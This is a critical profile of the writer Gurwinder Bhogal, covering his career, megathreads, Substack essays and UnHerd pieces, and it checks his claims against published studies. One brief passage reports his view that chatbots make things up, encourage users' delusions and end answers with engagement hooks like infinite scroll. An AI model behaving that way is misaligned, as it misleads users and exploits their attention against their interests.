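# Gurwinder Bhogal: his career from web development to The Prism and UnHerd

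## Who is Gurwinder Bhogal, and how did a web developer gain a following on Twitter?

Gurwinder Bhogal is a British-Indian writer on psychology and technology who publishes mainly on Twitter (officially X since 2023) and Substack, a platform for publishing newsletters and selling subscriptions to them. On Twitter he posts as @G_S_Bhogal and writes "megathreads", long series of linked posts, each briefly explaining one concept. On Substack he writes *The Prism*. In both he mostly asks why people believe things that aren't true, and how the internet makes this worse. Before that he was a web developer, and for some years he studied violent extremists first-hand.

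### From web development to psychology

On the newsletter's About page, which he signs only as Gurwinder, he calls himself a former web developer. As part of his pitch to readers, he says the job taught him how tech companies use information to manipulate people. He does not name an employer or give dates there.

Other people describe him differently. Hachette India's author page, *Gurwinder Bhogal*, mentions his "background as a computer scientist". Chris Williamson, who has interviewed him at least eight times on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, calls him "a programmer and a writer". That phrase opens the October 2021 and July 2024 episode descriptions in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about gurwinder*, a catalogue of podcast episodes, and Williamson was still using it for Modern Wisdom's *19 Uncomfortable Truths About Human Nature* (2026).

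These labels don't mean the same thing. A web developer builds websites for a living, "computer scientist" usually suggests a degree or a research post, and "programmer" suggests someone who still writes code for work. In May 2023, Bhogal told Amit Varma, host of The Seen and the Unseen, in the episode *Gurwinder Bhogal Examines Human Nature* that he had a computer science background but no longer worked in tech. Williamson's present tense therefore looks like an old blurb that nobody updated. "Former web developer" is the safest of the three labels because it is the narrowest and the one Bhogal chose for himself.

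He also told Varma that he now works in psychology. When Meghan Murphy had him on her podcast *The Same Drugs* in October 2023, she introduced him as an "amateur psychologist" (her quotation marks), which seems more accurate, since he works as a writer.

Bhogal gave Varma roughly this reason for changing subject. Social media algorithms reward loud, partisan and simple posts because people respond to them. People respond that way because most human evolution took place in small groups of hunter-gatherers, where it helped to believe what the tribe believed and to want the enemy tribe to lose. Habits that once helped people survive with little information now make it harder to find the truth. The algorithms reflect those habits, so Bhogal decided to work on the habits instead of the software.

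The evolutionary part of this argument is fairly standard. The conclusion is less secure, because people with the same human nature behave differently when the software is different. Bhogal seems to agree, since in the same conversation he recommends the block and mute buttons, which change what a user sees but not the user's brain. Still, the argument explains why a man with his training ended up writing about bias.

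### Quilliam and the study of extremists

As a second credential, Bhogal writes on the About page that he spent years "stalking and studying" one of the deadliest terrorist groups in the West, which he doesn't name, and that he saw first-hand how dangerous delusions spread from mind to mind.

Podcast hosts have added some detail. The rapper and podcaster Zuby titled an episode "Undercover in England's Extremist Scene", and according to its description, Bhogal infiltrated an extremist group in a British town north of London. Murphy's episode covers how Luton, which is north of London, became a "jihadi hub". Bhogal also recalled personal dealings with members of Al-Muhajiroun, a British jihadist organisation, in the March 2026 *Modern Wisdom* episode *19 Uncomfortable Truths About Human Nature*, according to a summary by Shortform, a company that condenses books and podcasts. Al-Muhajiroun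 may be the group on the About page, but the summary doesn't mention Bhogal making that connection, and having met members of a group is a weaker claim than having studied it for years.

The evidence linking Bhogal to Quilliam, a counter-extremism think tank that Maajid Nawaz helped to found, consists of two short statements. He has written that he "once worked with" the organisation, and Hachette India lists its blog among the places that have published his work. Neither statement gives his job title, so he could have done anything from holding a staff post to writing a few articles, though the blog suggests that writing was at least part of it.

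Bhogal is the only witness to his undercover work, which is perhaps unavoidable with work of that kind. His later writing clearly reflects what he took from it. In Williamson's interview, he described how the men in Al-Muhajiroun were kind to members of their own circle while taking part in violent extremism. He used the story to argue that strong empathy for an in-group can go together with cruelty to everyone else.

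### The early articles

Hachette India names four publications besides the Quilliam blog: *Areo*, *Quillette*, *The Humanist* and *The Sunday Express*. The first two are online magazines of essays and opinion. The notes to Bhogal's October 2021 interview on the podcast *Two for Tea* link to a piece from each. The older piece is "How Not to De-Radicalize a Twitter Neo-Nazi", which *Areo* published on 28 October 2017. Its title refers to both of his interests, extremism and Twitter.

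The other is *Alex Jones Was Victimized by One Oligopoly. But He Perpetuated Another*, published in Quillette on 30 September 2018. Twitter had just joined Apple, Facebook, Spotify and YouTube in banning Jones, an American conspiracy theorist, and commentators on the left and the right were worried about how much power the platforms had. Bhogal shares their worry but thinks they are missing a larger one, which is how Jones became so influential.

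Bhogal begins with the Matthew principle, the tendency of advantage to bring further advantage. Facebook, for example, grows because people's friends are already on it. He argues that ideas grow the same way, because exposure leads to more exposure, so a few political narratives come to dominate debate much as a few firms dominate technology. He singles out the left's social-justice narrative and the right's anti-globalist narrative. Both divide people into the victims, oppressors and rescuers of the Karpman drama triangle. People who see politics this way treat anyone who disagrees with them as an oppressor and feel justified in using nearly any tactic against that person. This leads to harassment, firings and threats that make people afraid to speak. Bhogal considers this a bigger danger to free speech than the tech companies, and he wants readers to oppose both without casting themselves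 as victims.

The evidence is the weak part of Bhogal's argument. He lists six cases of violence, from 2009 onwards, by people who had read or watched Jones's material, but concedes that it is hard to tell how much Jones influenced them. He then cites a study of 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany, which found about 50 percent more attacks where Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. But that finding is about a platform, so if it shows anything here, it arguably supports the people who were worried about Facebook.

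The method matters more to Bhogal's later career than Jones does. He names the Matthew principle, the network effect and the drama triangle, defines each in about a sentence, and applies it. Without the connecting prose, the text would be close to a megathread.

### How a megathread works

OSV, the company behind the podcast *Infinite Loops*, has reprinted entries from three of them:

- 7 February 2020, "40 powerful concepts for understanding the world"
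- 11 February 2022, "40 useful concepts you should know"
- 18 March 2023, "40 mind-expanding concepts you should know"

By April 2023 the first had 53,000 likes and the second 62,000, according to the *Infinite Loops* episode notes in ivy.fm's catalogue. Williamson's show notes link to two more from the middle of 2022.

The format depends on Twitter's 280-character limit for ordinary posts, since each post has to fit the name of a concept, its definition and, if there's room, an example. The 2020 entry on Goodhart's law, at about 275 characters, defines the law (a measure that becomes a goal stops being a measure) and illustrates it with a story about colonial India, in which the British paid for dead snakes and people responded by breeding snakes. Each post makes sense on its own, so readers can share a single entry, and anyone who sees it can click through to the other thirty-nine.

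Most of the concepts are borrowed, and condensing them can introduce errors. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy, arguing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The familiar wording, that a measure stops being a *good* measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Bhogal's entry uses her phrasing under Goodhart's name but drops "good", which makes the law slightly wrong. The snakes in the entry come from a separate anecdote, usually called the "cobra effect", for which the documentary evidence is thin. The entry still gets the basic idea across.

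In the same thread, Bhogal warns about the Woozle effect, in which a claim that starts without evidence gains credibility because one article after another cites it. His own entries have no references either, at least as OSV reprints them.

A few of the concepts are his own. OSV identifies "Radical Phase Transition", from the 2020 thread, as Bhogal's term. He proposes that extremist movements can be like solids (tyrannies), liquids (insurgencies) or gases (conspiracy theories). Under pressure, a tyranny becomes an insurgency and then a conspiracy theory, while a conspiracy theory left alone changes in the opposite direction. The analogy reverses the physics, since pressure tends to condense a gas. Still, this is a real hypothesis about how movements respond to repression, and it presumably draws on his years around extremists, though a single post is too short to test it against a case. "Gurwinder's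 Defibrillator", from 2023, is an appeal for sympathy rather than an explanation, on the grounds that everyone is struggling with a life they did not choose.

### From threads to podcasts

Podcast hosts soon became interested in the megathreads. *Two for Tea* interviewed Bhogal on 10 October 2021, and his first listed appearance on *Modern Wisdom* followed six days later. Williamson says he arranged it after someone tagged him in "a monstrous thread". That episode covers fifteen mental models in 94 minutes, or about six minutes for each concept, which Twitter had limited to 280 characters. Williamson has kept the same format since, picking between fourteen and nineteen entries from the latest thread for Bhogal to expand on.

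The episodes' titles changed over time, though their material stayed much the same. The 2021 episode and the first of 2022 had "mental models" in their titles. The March 2023 episode was called *14 Shocking Lessons About Human Nature*, and the titles of the July 2024 and March 2026 episodes used the phrase "uncomfortable truths". Williamson presumably chose these titles.

Bhogal first appeared on Jim O'Shaughnessy's podcast, *Infinite Loops*, in an episode dated 13 April 2023, which linked to all three of the megathreads above. Varma's interview followed in May 2023, and Bhogal was invited back to *Infinite Loops* in August 2024. Other podcasts have discussed his tweets without having him as a guest. On 16 February 2022, five days after the second thread in the list, *Brain Roast with Dr HPM* released an episode of forty life tips based on forty of his tweets. The host of the *Man Overseas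 Podcast* worked through one of the lists over two solo episodes in January 2025 and took up another in January 2026. A service called Podcast Notes condenses the concepts from the *Modern Wisdom* interviews into bullet points about as short as the original tweets.

It is hard to say how many readers Bhogal gained from podcast appearances. ivy.fm lists 49 episodes on 27 podcasts, but the total includes episodes with a New York property developer and a Punjabi short-story writer who share his first name, and download figures wouldn't show how many listeners went on to follow him. Listeners could find his work through the show notes. The notes for Williamson's first episode with him linked to his Twitter account and two megathreads, and from June 2022 the notes also linked to his newsletter.

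### *The Perils of Audience Capture*

Bhogal's 2022 essay *The Perils of Audience Capture* gives his own account of how his following grew. Audience capture is when a public figure gradually becomes what their audience rewards. Bhogal did a lot to popularise the term, though he did not coin it.

His main example is Nicholas Perry, who in 2016 was a 24-year-old vegan posting violin videos to very few viewers. Perry gave up veganism and began filming himself eating. Viewers dared him to eat more, and he did. As "Nikocado Avocado" he gained over six million subscribers while his health got worse. Bhogal thinks that, besides the obvious commercial motive, a less conscious process was at work. He draws on the sociologist Charles Cooley's idea of the "looking glass self", which holds that people form a personality by imagining how others see them. This works well enough among family and friends,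 who know you and care how you turn out. Online, the imagined observers are strangers who respond most to your most outlandish behaviour. You exaggerate that behaviour, the exaggeration becomes your brand, and eventually anything else feels fake to the audience and to you.

He then applies this to politics, using Louise Mensch, a former Conservative politician, and Maajid Nawaz of Quilliam as examples. Bhogal says both won large new audiences by voicing suspicions and were then drawn into wilder theories to satisfy them. Nawaz is the stronger evidence, because Bhogal knew his earlier work and remembered him as careful. But three people who changed dramatically can't show how common the process is. It is also hard to tell whether the audience changed the writer or the writer changed his mind first and attracted a new audience. Bhogal himself hedges on this, writing that the audience's expectations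 "seem" to have spurred Nawaz on.

Near the end, Bhogal writes that audience capture has probably affected every influencer to some degree, himself included, and that he is no authority on how far. But he thinks he has suffered less than most because he chose his audience with care. His biggest jumps in follower count came from the megathreads, which cover many topics from many angles, so he argues that anyone who followed him because of them must be willing to consider new perspectives. He says he "hacked the system" because these followers expect him to be an independent thinker, which is what he wants to be, so any capture pushes him in a direction he likes.

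Bhogal's claim about follower jumps is probably true. He gives no figures, but he could see his own follower count on Twitter. His claim also fits how others found him. Varma discovered him when a megathread went viral, and Williamson also found him through a megathread.

The claim about open minds is much weaker. A list of biases also appeals to people who want to explain what is wrong with their opponents. In another essay, which OSV quotes, Bhogal complains that whenever he posts about a bias, leftists reply that it explains the right and rightists reply that it explains the left. Some of those replies will come from people who don't follow him, so they don't establish who his followers are. But in a different essay he reports that his mean-spirited tweets get ten times the likes and retweets of his reasonable ones. If so, the crowd around his account was rewarding him with attention for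 behaving worse, much as Perry's viewers rewarded Perry.

By Bhogal's own theory, audience capture is largely unconscious, so he is a poor judge of whether he has been captured. He also says that nobody can know an online audience from what some of its members choose to post, which means he can't be confident that his followers are open-minded. An audience that expects independence can also reward a performance of it, and the performer might mistake that for real independence.

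Bhogal's list of forty concepts did very well in February 2020, and he has returned to the format ever since, on Twitter and in his newsletter. The newsletter's archive includes "40 Useful Concepts" for summer 2023 and "30 Useful Concepts" for autumn 2023 and spring 2024. From the outside, this looks like a mild case of audience capture by his own definition, affecting his format if not his opinions. He could fairly answer that a list of unrelated ideas confines a writer less than almost anything else an audience might have demanded.

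## What is The Prism, and what does he write about there?

*The Prism* is Bhogal's Substack newsletter of long essays and lists of concepts much like his megathreads. The oldest post on his home page is "The Intellectual Obesity Crisis", from 17 May 2022. That page shows only popular and recent posts, so there may be older ones. He probably didn't start much earlier, since the *Modern Wisdom* show notes only began linking to the newsletter in June 2022.

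### Purpose and funding

On the About page, Bhogal argues that people have plenty of information but little guidance on how to consume it or act on it. Without that "meta-knowledge", they bend whatever they read to fit what they already believe. He says web development taught him about the technological half of this problem and extremism research about the psychological half. He wants the newsletter to show how the two "conspire to fool us". The title refers to the way a glass prism splits light into colours, as Bhogal wants to split popular beliefs into the biases, delusions and agendas behind them.

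He put the idea more broadly in an August 2024 interview, OSV's *Gurwinder Bhogal's Guide to Modern Survival*. Humans evolved to deal with around 150 people but now hear about the whole planet's troubles, and he traces most of the problems "novel to our age" to this mismatch, including polarisation, misinformation and alienation. This explanation is too broad, because all three are much older than the internet and the mismatch can at most have made them worse. His better essays pick out a particular mechanism, which is easier to check.

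Bhogal wants most of his work to be free, but he needs an income to write full time, as he wants to do. Paid subscribers get exclusive posts and can ask him one question a month about anything. Founding Members, the top tier, can ask as many as they like within reason and have a one-to-one video call in which they suggest topics. He doesn't list prices or subscriber numbers on the About page.

He also promises Founding Members that they will be "central to my considerations". Giving his biggest spenders a say over his topics looks risky for a writer who worries about audience capture. The risk may be smaller than it seems, since he thinks most of the damage comes from performing for strangers, and he can get to know these members on video calls.

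Bhogal often makes part of a post free and reserves the rest for paying readers. He wrote *How to Find Good Information* (2023) after a subscriber asked how he decides what to read. He explained his method to everyone and kept the ten most interesting things he had found that month for paying subscribers.

### What he publishes and what readers like

He posts infrequently. The home page lists four posts for 2025: a list of ideas in January, an exchange of letters in March, a long essay in August and another list in December. He published more in 2024, with seven posts between late April and the end of the year. As of 12 March 2026, the December list was the newest post.

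Bhogal cut the lists from 40 concepts to 30 because several readers told him they were too long and because they were hitting email size limits, according to his note in *A guide to navigating the Digital Age*, an entry in the newsletter directory Reletter. The next two lists were "25 Useful Ideas for 2025" and "26 Useful Concepts for 2026", so the number now matches the year.

These were the most-liked posts on the home page on 12 March 2026:

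| Post | Published | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Social Media Shortens Your Life | 3 August 2025 | 8,928 | 234 |
| The Intellectual Obesity Crisis | 17 May 2022 | 6,614 | 197 |
| Why Everything is Becoming a Game | 20 April 2024 | 4,617 | 265 |
| Why You Are An NPC | 27 August 2023 | 3,081 | 292 |
| The Rise of Neotoddlerism | 8 August 2024 | 2,984 | 463 |
| Thoughts on Luigi Mangione | 22 December 2024 | 2,547 | 536 |
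| Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things | 13 February 2023 | 2,218 | 326 |
| 26 Useful Concepts for 2026 | 28 December 2025 | 2,069 | 130 |

Bhogal became known on Twitter for his lists, but his newsletter readers seem to prefer the essays. The December list had had only ten weeks to collect likes, but the older lists for 2025 and spring 2024 got even fewer. The August 2025 essay is the clearest success, with 3,980 likes by 27 September 2025 and more than twice as many by the following March. The posts with the most comments are more political, such as "The Rise of Neotoddlerism", which is about activists who behave like infants.

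Much of the rest is about how people mislead themselves or are misled by apps. In "Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things", as OSV summarises it, Bhogal argues that people often use intelligence to win status and fit in with their tribe, so clever people are especially good at misleading themselves. "Dramageddon" discusses a poll of more than 8,000 Americans in which half expected a civil war soon. He thinks they were wrong and blames their belief on Twitter, which he says attracts toxic people and then amplifies them. "TikTok is a Time Bomb" is about an app whose recommendation engine is the whole product, whereas Facebook's is one feature among many.

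The three most popular essays are all about what phones and the internet do to the people who use them.

### The Intellectual Obesity Crisis

Bhogal compares information to sugar, which humans evolved to crave because it was scarce. That craving became a liability once industry could produce sugar cheaply, and he thinks the same has happened with information. The brain treats information as a reward whether or not it is useful, so the easiest way to get attention is to mass-produce "junk info".

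By junk he means information that people can't use, even if it is true. One of his examples is a photo of a home-made burger, posted without the recipe. Dostoevsky's novels are fiction, but he counts them as nourishing because they teach readers about people. The junk that spreads furthest provokes strong emotions, especially outrage, and he accuses the *New York Times* of producing it deliberately. People who consume enough junk become intellectually obese. They half-remember a great deal, can't tell what matters, and get worked up about trivia, which leads them to consume more junk.

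His main evidence is a 2019 Berkeley study. He says it showed that the brain's dopamine system responds to information just as it does to food, and he adds that we crave information whether or not it is accurate or useful. The study appears to be Kenji Kobayashi and Ming Hsu's "Common neural code for reward and information value". Kobayashi and Hsu scanned people's brains while offering to sell them information about a lottery with cash prizes. Activity in two reward regions, the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, tracked how much each person valued the information, and the pattern resembled the one for the value of the lottery itself.

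So the brain does seem to treat information as a kind of reward, although the study compared information with money rather than food, and the scanner measured blood oxygen, not dopamine. The bigger problem for Bhogal's argument is that usefulness did matter. The amount people would pay for information depended partly on how much it could help them make a better choice, and partly on the pleasure of anticipation. A weaker version of his argument still holds. If usefulness accounts for only part of information's appeal, junk information can still appeal to people for other reasons.

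His definition of junk is less consistent. In 2022, he judged information by whether it improves your life or understanding. Sixteen months later, *How to Find Good Information* defines good information as whatever changes how you think or act, or how certain you are, and junk as whatever leaves you unchanged. By that test, a persuasive lie is good information, and so is an infuriating news story that hardens your opinion of the other party. The 2022 definition is vaguer but closer to what he seems to mean.

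As a remedy, he suggests asking how you will feel about a piece of information in 10 minutes, 10 months and 10 years. Trying to become a better writer worked for him, because writers owe it to their readers to filter out bad information and regularly have to shut out all information to think. In the 2023 post he also distinguishes "fishing", or browsing until something catches your eye, from "hunting" for the answer to a question. He thinks most people fish too much, and in polluted water. He follows more than 600 Twitter accounts but mostly reads them through lists he has made for particular purposes, and he says he spends most of his reading time on academic studies.

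### Why Everything is Becoming a Game

*Why Everything is Becoming a Game* (2024) begins with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained pigeons to peck a button for food. Bhogal takes three lessons from Skinner: immediate rewards work better than delayed ones, unpredictable rewards work better than reliable ones, and "conditioned" rewards work better than those animals want from birth. The pigeons learned to like the click of the food dispenser because food came with it, and they kept pecking for the click after the food ran out. Points and likes work the same way, because people associate them with status and never get enough of them.

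Gamification, adding features like these to things that aren't games, seemed harmless at first. An online quiz called FreeRice gave away 20 billion grains of rice within six months, and stairs that worked as piano keys raised stair use at a Stockholm station by 66 percent. Facebook added likes in 2009, and other companies saw how well likes held people's attention. Bhogal's later examples include the shopping app Temu, which has puzzles and roulette wheels, and employers such as Amazon that keep score of how fast people work.

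To explain why people go along with this, he turns to Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with homemade bombs. Kaczynski believed that technology had solved the problems human brains evolved to solve, and that people now filled the gap with "surrogate activities" such as sports, hobbies and shopping. Bhogal calls the bombings unforgivable but thinks Kaczynski's diagnosis was prescient. He argues that religion, nation, family and work are weakening, and that games offer clear goals to people who have lost the goals these once gave them.

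The danger is that the score replaces the thing it stands for. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, measured progress in Vietnam by counting bodies and missed the loss of public support. This is close to Goodhart's law, which Bhogal included in his 2020 thread. Companies can't easily give up gamification, because one that refuses to exploit people's love of games will lose customers to one that does. Bhogal therefore calls gamification "the fate of a digital capitalist society".

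Most of his evidence is stories. His broadest research-backed claim is that over a hundred studies show lower well-being in people who put extrinsic goals ahead of intrinsic ones. That matches a 2023 meta-analysis by Emma Bradshaw and colleagues, who pooled 105 studies with about 70,000 participants and found a correlation of roughly −0.2. But in that research, extrinsic goals are things like wealth, fame or beauty, and intrinsic goals are things like close relationships or personal growth. Bhogal instead contrasts chasing prizes and high scores with doing things for love. Someone who fills progress bars in a language app is chasing a score, but might well be after personal growth. The research is also largely correlational, so it can't show that the goals cause the unhappiness.

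Skinner's third lesson is shakier than Bhogal makes it sound, too. A conditioned reward normally loses its pull once the original reward stops coming. If likes stopped bringing any status at all, people should eventually lose interest in them. (He also gets a couple of details wrong. Skinner's animals at Harvard in the 1930s were rats, and Kaczynski graduated at 20, not 18. Nothing in the argument depends on either.)

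Bhogal ends with five rules for choosing games:

- Prefer long-term goals to short-term ones.
- Prefer hard games to easy ones.
- Prefer games in which everyone can gain.
- Prefer games you would play for their own sake.
- Prefer rewards that nobody can measure.

Skinner's pigeons kept pecking because they were in a cage, he writes, and his readers aren't.

Adrian Hon disagreed in a comment under the essay. Hon co-created *Zombies, Run!*, a running app that Bhogal recommends, and wrote *You've Been Played*, a book criticising gamification. He is generally less worried about gamification than Bhogal. His main concern is games that people have little choice but to play, because an employer or school runs them or they come built into a device.

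This is a good objection, and Bhogal's own examples support it. He says workers who fall below the minimum rate may lose money, and advice to pick a better game doesn't help them much. His rules also fit badly with his claim that competition forces every company to gamify. If he is right about that, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds all companies, and he doesn't propose one.

### How Social Media Shortens Your Life

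In *How Social Media Shortens Your Life* (2025), Bhogal distinguishes between how long something feels at the time and how long it seems afterwards. Waiting at an airport drags because you keep checking the clock, but it later seems brief because you remember so little of it. A holiday flies by but later seems long because you remember so much. He argues that time on social media seems short both during and afterwards, because scrolling takes your mind off the time and leaves you almost nothing to remember.

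He explains the first effect by comparing feeds to casinos. Bill Friedman, a gambling addict who became a casino manager, recommended winding paths without sharp corners. A right-angle turn forces people to decide where they are going, and they might decide to leave. Reaching the end of a feed used to force the same decision, until platforms introduced infinite scroll and autoplay. Bhogal doesn't show that app designers got the idea from casinos, but his argument doesn't depend on that. They could have found it themselves by testing what keeps people scrolling.

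The memory problem comes mainly from the lack of a story. People remember information better as stories, and they use stories to keep track of time, but each post in a feed is unrelated to the next. Alarming posts don't help, because when every post is alarming, the brain starts to treat alarm as routine.

The central evidence is a set of experiments in which people using TikTok and Instagram began to underestimate their time on the apps within minutes, even when told to keep track. Bhogal doesn't say how many people took part or how large their errors were. He also mentions the "30-minute ick factor", the feeling of looking up and finding that half an hour has gone. The phrase comes from University of Washington research in which Amanda Baughan and colleagues gave 43 Americans a Twitter app called Chirp in 2022. Eighteen of them, fewer than half, agreed at least once in response to a pop-up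 that they were using it without really paying attention. Design changes such as labels showing what people had already read reduced the problem, which supports Bhogal's point about endings. But some participants said that losing themselves in the feed could be a welcome break.

His claim about looking back is weaker. In 2020 Sindhu Ernala and colleagues compared survey answers from 49,934 people in 15 countries with Facebook's logs, and found that people tended to overestimate the time they spent on Facebook. If people forgot their scrolling as completely as Bhogal suggests, they should have guessed too low. The test is imperfect because estimating your usual Facebook use is different from sensing how long last year felt, and some of the researchers worked at Facebook. Still, Bhogal's title is a claim about how long a life feels, and he cites no study that measured that.

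In the most speculative part of the essay, he suggests that screens may also speed up biological ageing, based on a study of 7,212 adults. He admits that heavy users' other unhealthy habits may explain the link.

Bhogal makes only modest claims for quitting social media. He cites a study of 35,000 people in which leaving it slightly improved their mental health. This appears to be a pair of randomised experiments that Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran before the 2020 US election. People who gave up Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who gave it up for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04. Both effects are small, as Bhogal says, and he also reports that quitters often spent the time they saved on other apps.

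He therefore recommends filling life with stories, strong feelings, surprises and deliberate choices, which stick in the memory. His own method, for several weeks, was to allow himself only videos by people with terminal cancer whenever he found himself on YouTube out of habit. YouTube now keeps recommending more of them, which reminds him to stop wasting time.

### Where AI comes in

AI is a small part of Bhogal's work. In a couple of paragraphs of the August 2025 essay, he argues that chatbots are turning into mazes as well. He says they ramble, make things up and encourage users' delusions. They also increasingly end answers with a question or an offer of more help, which he compares to infinite scroll. He still considers them very useful to people who know what they came for.

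He says more in *Avoiding the Automation of your Heart* (2025), a month-long exchange of eight letters with Freya India, who writes about young women and the internet. The first three letters are free to read. India worries that young people will stop trusting any instinct they haven't checked with ChatGPT. Bhogal shares the worry but thinks the effect depends on the person. He writes that someone with little agency would send the first chat-up line the chatbot produced, while someone with more would ask for several, choose the best and learn from choosing. He therefore calls AI a "personality amplifier" and expects the gap between such people to keep growing. He applied the same idea, the Matthew principle, to fame in his 2018 *Quillette* article.

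He gives no evidence for the amplifier idea, and some evidence points the other way. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped the newest and least skilled the most and hardly helped the best. Bhogal could still be right, because skill at a job isn't the same as agency and he is thinking about decades of dependence, but the gap doesn't have to widen.

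He advises India to practise thinking, preferably by writing, because people naturally avoid thinking. He cites a 2014 experiment in which participants alone in a room gave themselves electric shocks, and concludes that they "preferred being zapped to thinking". But most participants did not shock themselves during their 15 minutes alone; 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women did.

In May 2024, Bhogal talked to the philosopher Peter Boghossian and the journalist Christina Buttons for nearly an hour and a half. According to the episode description on ivy.fm, he discussed AI models' biases, their "manipulation by left-leaning initiatives" and the difficulty of testing and correcting them, though this was probably a minor topic. *Tech & AI Manipulation, Fixing Societal Problems, DEI, & More* (Boghossian, 2024) mentions AI in its title but describes only a discussion of Bhogal's thread "10 Ways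 to Avoid Being Fooled".

In a study published that July, David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, and most of the chatbots scored left of centre. He cautioned that this didn't show their makers had introduced the lean deliberately.

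## What has he published in UnHerd and elsewhere, and has he announced a book?

Most of Bhogal's recent writing outside *The Prism* has appeared in UnHerd, a British opinion site. In July 2026, his UnHerd author page listed eleven pieces, published between 28 June 2023 and 1 January 2026. At roughly one piece every three months, he is an occasional contributor rather than a columnist. UnHerd calls him "a blogger who writes about technology and psychology".

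He has written less for other outlets. His articles for *Areo* and *Quillette* came before the newsletter. The Free Press, an American news and opinion site, lists two pieces by him, from December 2024 and August 2025. In *Is Social Media Rotting Our Brain*, a podcast episode with Bhogal, the writer Katherine Brodsky names the same outlets as Hachette India, plus UnHerd. She also says he worked on projects like Microsoft's search engine Bing before leaving the tech industry to freelance, which is more detail than he gives on his own About page.

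### The same essays in two places

Most of the UnHerd pieces have a close counterpart in *The Prism*:

| UnHerd | Date | *The Prism* | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is liberal society making us ill? | 28 June 2023 | The Pathologization Pandemic | 6 July 2023 |
| How games are used to control you | 13 April 2024 | Why Everything is Becoming a Game | 20 April 2024 |
| The scourge of Neotoddler protestors | 6 August 2024 | The Rise of Neotoddlerism | 8 August 2024 |
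| The Menendez brothers prey on empathy | 7 December 2024 | How Empathy Makes Us Cruel and Irrational | 13 December 2024 |
| When I met Luigi Mangione | 24 December 2024 | Thoughts on Luigi Mangione | 22 December 2024 |
| 25 concepts you need to navigate 2025 | 6 January 2025 | 25 Useful Ideas for 2025 | 2 January 2025 |
| Social media is engineering amnesia | 1 August 2025 | How Social Media Shortens Your Life | 3 August 2025 |
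| How to navigate the Year of Slop | 1 January 2026 | 26 Useful Concepts for 2026 | 28 December 2025 |

(The first two pairings and the one for January 2025 rest on titles, subjects and dates.)

The essays in the table came out in UnHerd first and in the newsletter two to eight days later, except for the piece on Mangione, who was a newsletter subscriber. The lists came out in the newsletter first. UnHerd presumably wants to be first with an essay, and a few days' delay makes little difference to Bhogal's subscribers.

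The three UnHerd pieces missing from the table are probably related to his earlier writing. One is about TikTok, the subject of a newsletter essay from two years earlier. The other two are lists, and UnHerd says it edited "33 concepts to survive the year", from January 2024, from earlier lists in *The Prism*. Its entry on Goodhart's law includes the word "good", which Bhogal left out of his 2020 tweet, and replaces the snake example with schools that teach to the test. Another entry makes a new mistake by using "Braess' paradox" to mean that traffic grows to fill the roads available. Braess's paradox is the finding that a new road can slow everyone down even if traffic doesn't grow.

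Bhogal published three versions of his August 2025 essay on social media and time within a week. "Social media is engineering amnesia" appeared in UnHerd on 1 August, the newsletter version in *The Prism* on 3 August, and "Social Media Shortens Your Life. Here's How to Get Time Back" in The Free Press on 7 August. All three include the comparison with casinos. The *Prism* version also has the shakiest part of the essay, speculation about biological ageing, and the most personal, a story about watching videos by people with terminal cancer. Neither is in the UnHerd version.

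### Neotoddlers

UnHerd published "The scourge of Neotoddler protestors" during the anti-immigration riots of August 2024. Bhogal defines "neotoddlerism" as the view that people can bring about utopia by acting like three-year-olds. He dates it to around 2009, when enough people had smartphones and social media for strangers to organise easily. He argues that theatrical behaviour spreads well online, so activists learned to make shocking clips instead of good arguments. His examples are the rioters on the right and, on the left, activists such as Just Stop Oil, a climate group whose members had just sprayed orange paint inside Heathrow Airport. He thinks the rioters were mostly venting frustration, while the left-wing activists mostly want attention and are better at getting it.

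His best evidence is that in June 2024 more than 60,000 people marched through London for wildlife and got little coverage, while at about the same time a handful of Just Stop Oil protesters squirted paint on Stonehenge and made the front page of every major British newspaper. Bhogal blames readers, because the press prints what they click on, and he tells them to ignore such stunts. The mechanism is close to audience capture, with protesters in place of influencers.

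The comparison shows that outrageous protests get attention. Bhogal also claims that they backfire, because the public supports climate action but dislikes Just Stop Oil. That doesn't follow, since people can dislike a group and still become more supportive of its cause. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after a week of Just Stop Oil motorway protests in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.

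Bhogal cites the American civil rights movement as an example of the right way to protest, but many of its tactics were unpopular too. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 57 percent of Americans said that sit-ins and similar demonstrations would hurt the cause of integration. He may still be right that having leaders who could negotiate helped the movement.

*The Rise of Neotoddlerism*, which he posted two days later, is a longer version of the same essay, and many paragraphs match almost word for word. He adds more examples of stunts, a longer quotation from the philosopher Eric Hoffer on boredom and mass movements, and a counter-protest in Walthamstow the day after UnHerd published. A few passages appear only in UnHerd, including one where he writes that the activists see the war in Gaza as a fairy tale with Palestine as the damsel, Hamas as the knight and Israel as the dragon.

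### The Menendez brothers

The two versions of the Menendez essay differ in a more important way. Lyle and Erik Menendez shot their parents dead in Beverly Hills in 1989 and later said their father had sexually abused them. Interest in the case surged after a Netflix series about it in 2024, and more than 400,000 people signed a petition to free the brothers.

In "The Menendez brothers prey on empathy", Bhogal argues that the brothers were never victims. They did not mention abuse to Erik's therapist or to their first lawyer, they had already committed burglaries, and after the killings they bought Rolexes and Porsches. He blames their popularity on empathy, the attempt to feel what someone else feels. He argues that people can only empathise with their own idea of a person, and that a good actor can shape that idea.

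He supports this with an experiment in which participants could move a terminally ill girl called Sheri up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed help more. A third of those told to be objective moved her up, compared with three quarters of those told to empathise. This is good evidence that empathy can override fairness, but Bhogal makes the much bigger claim that empathy makes people "gullible, biased, dishonest, cruel, and unjust". Daniel Batson, the psychologist who led the Sheri experiment, is better known for experiments in which empathy made people more willing to help a stranger even when helping left them worse off.

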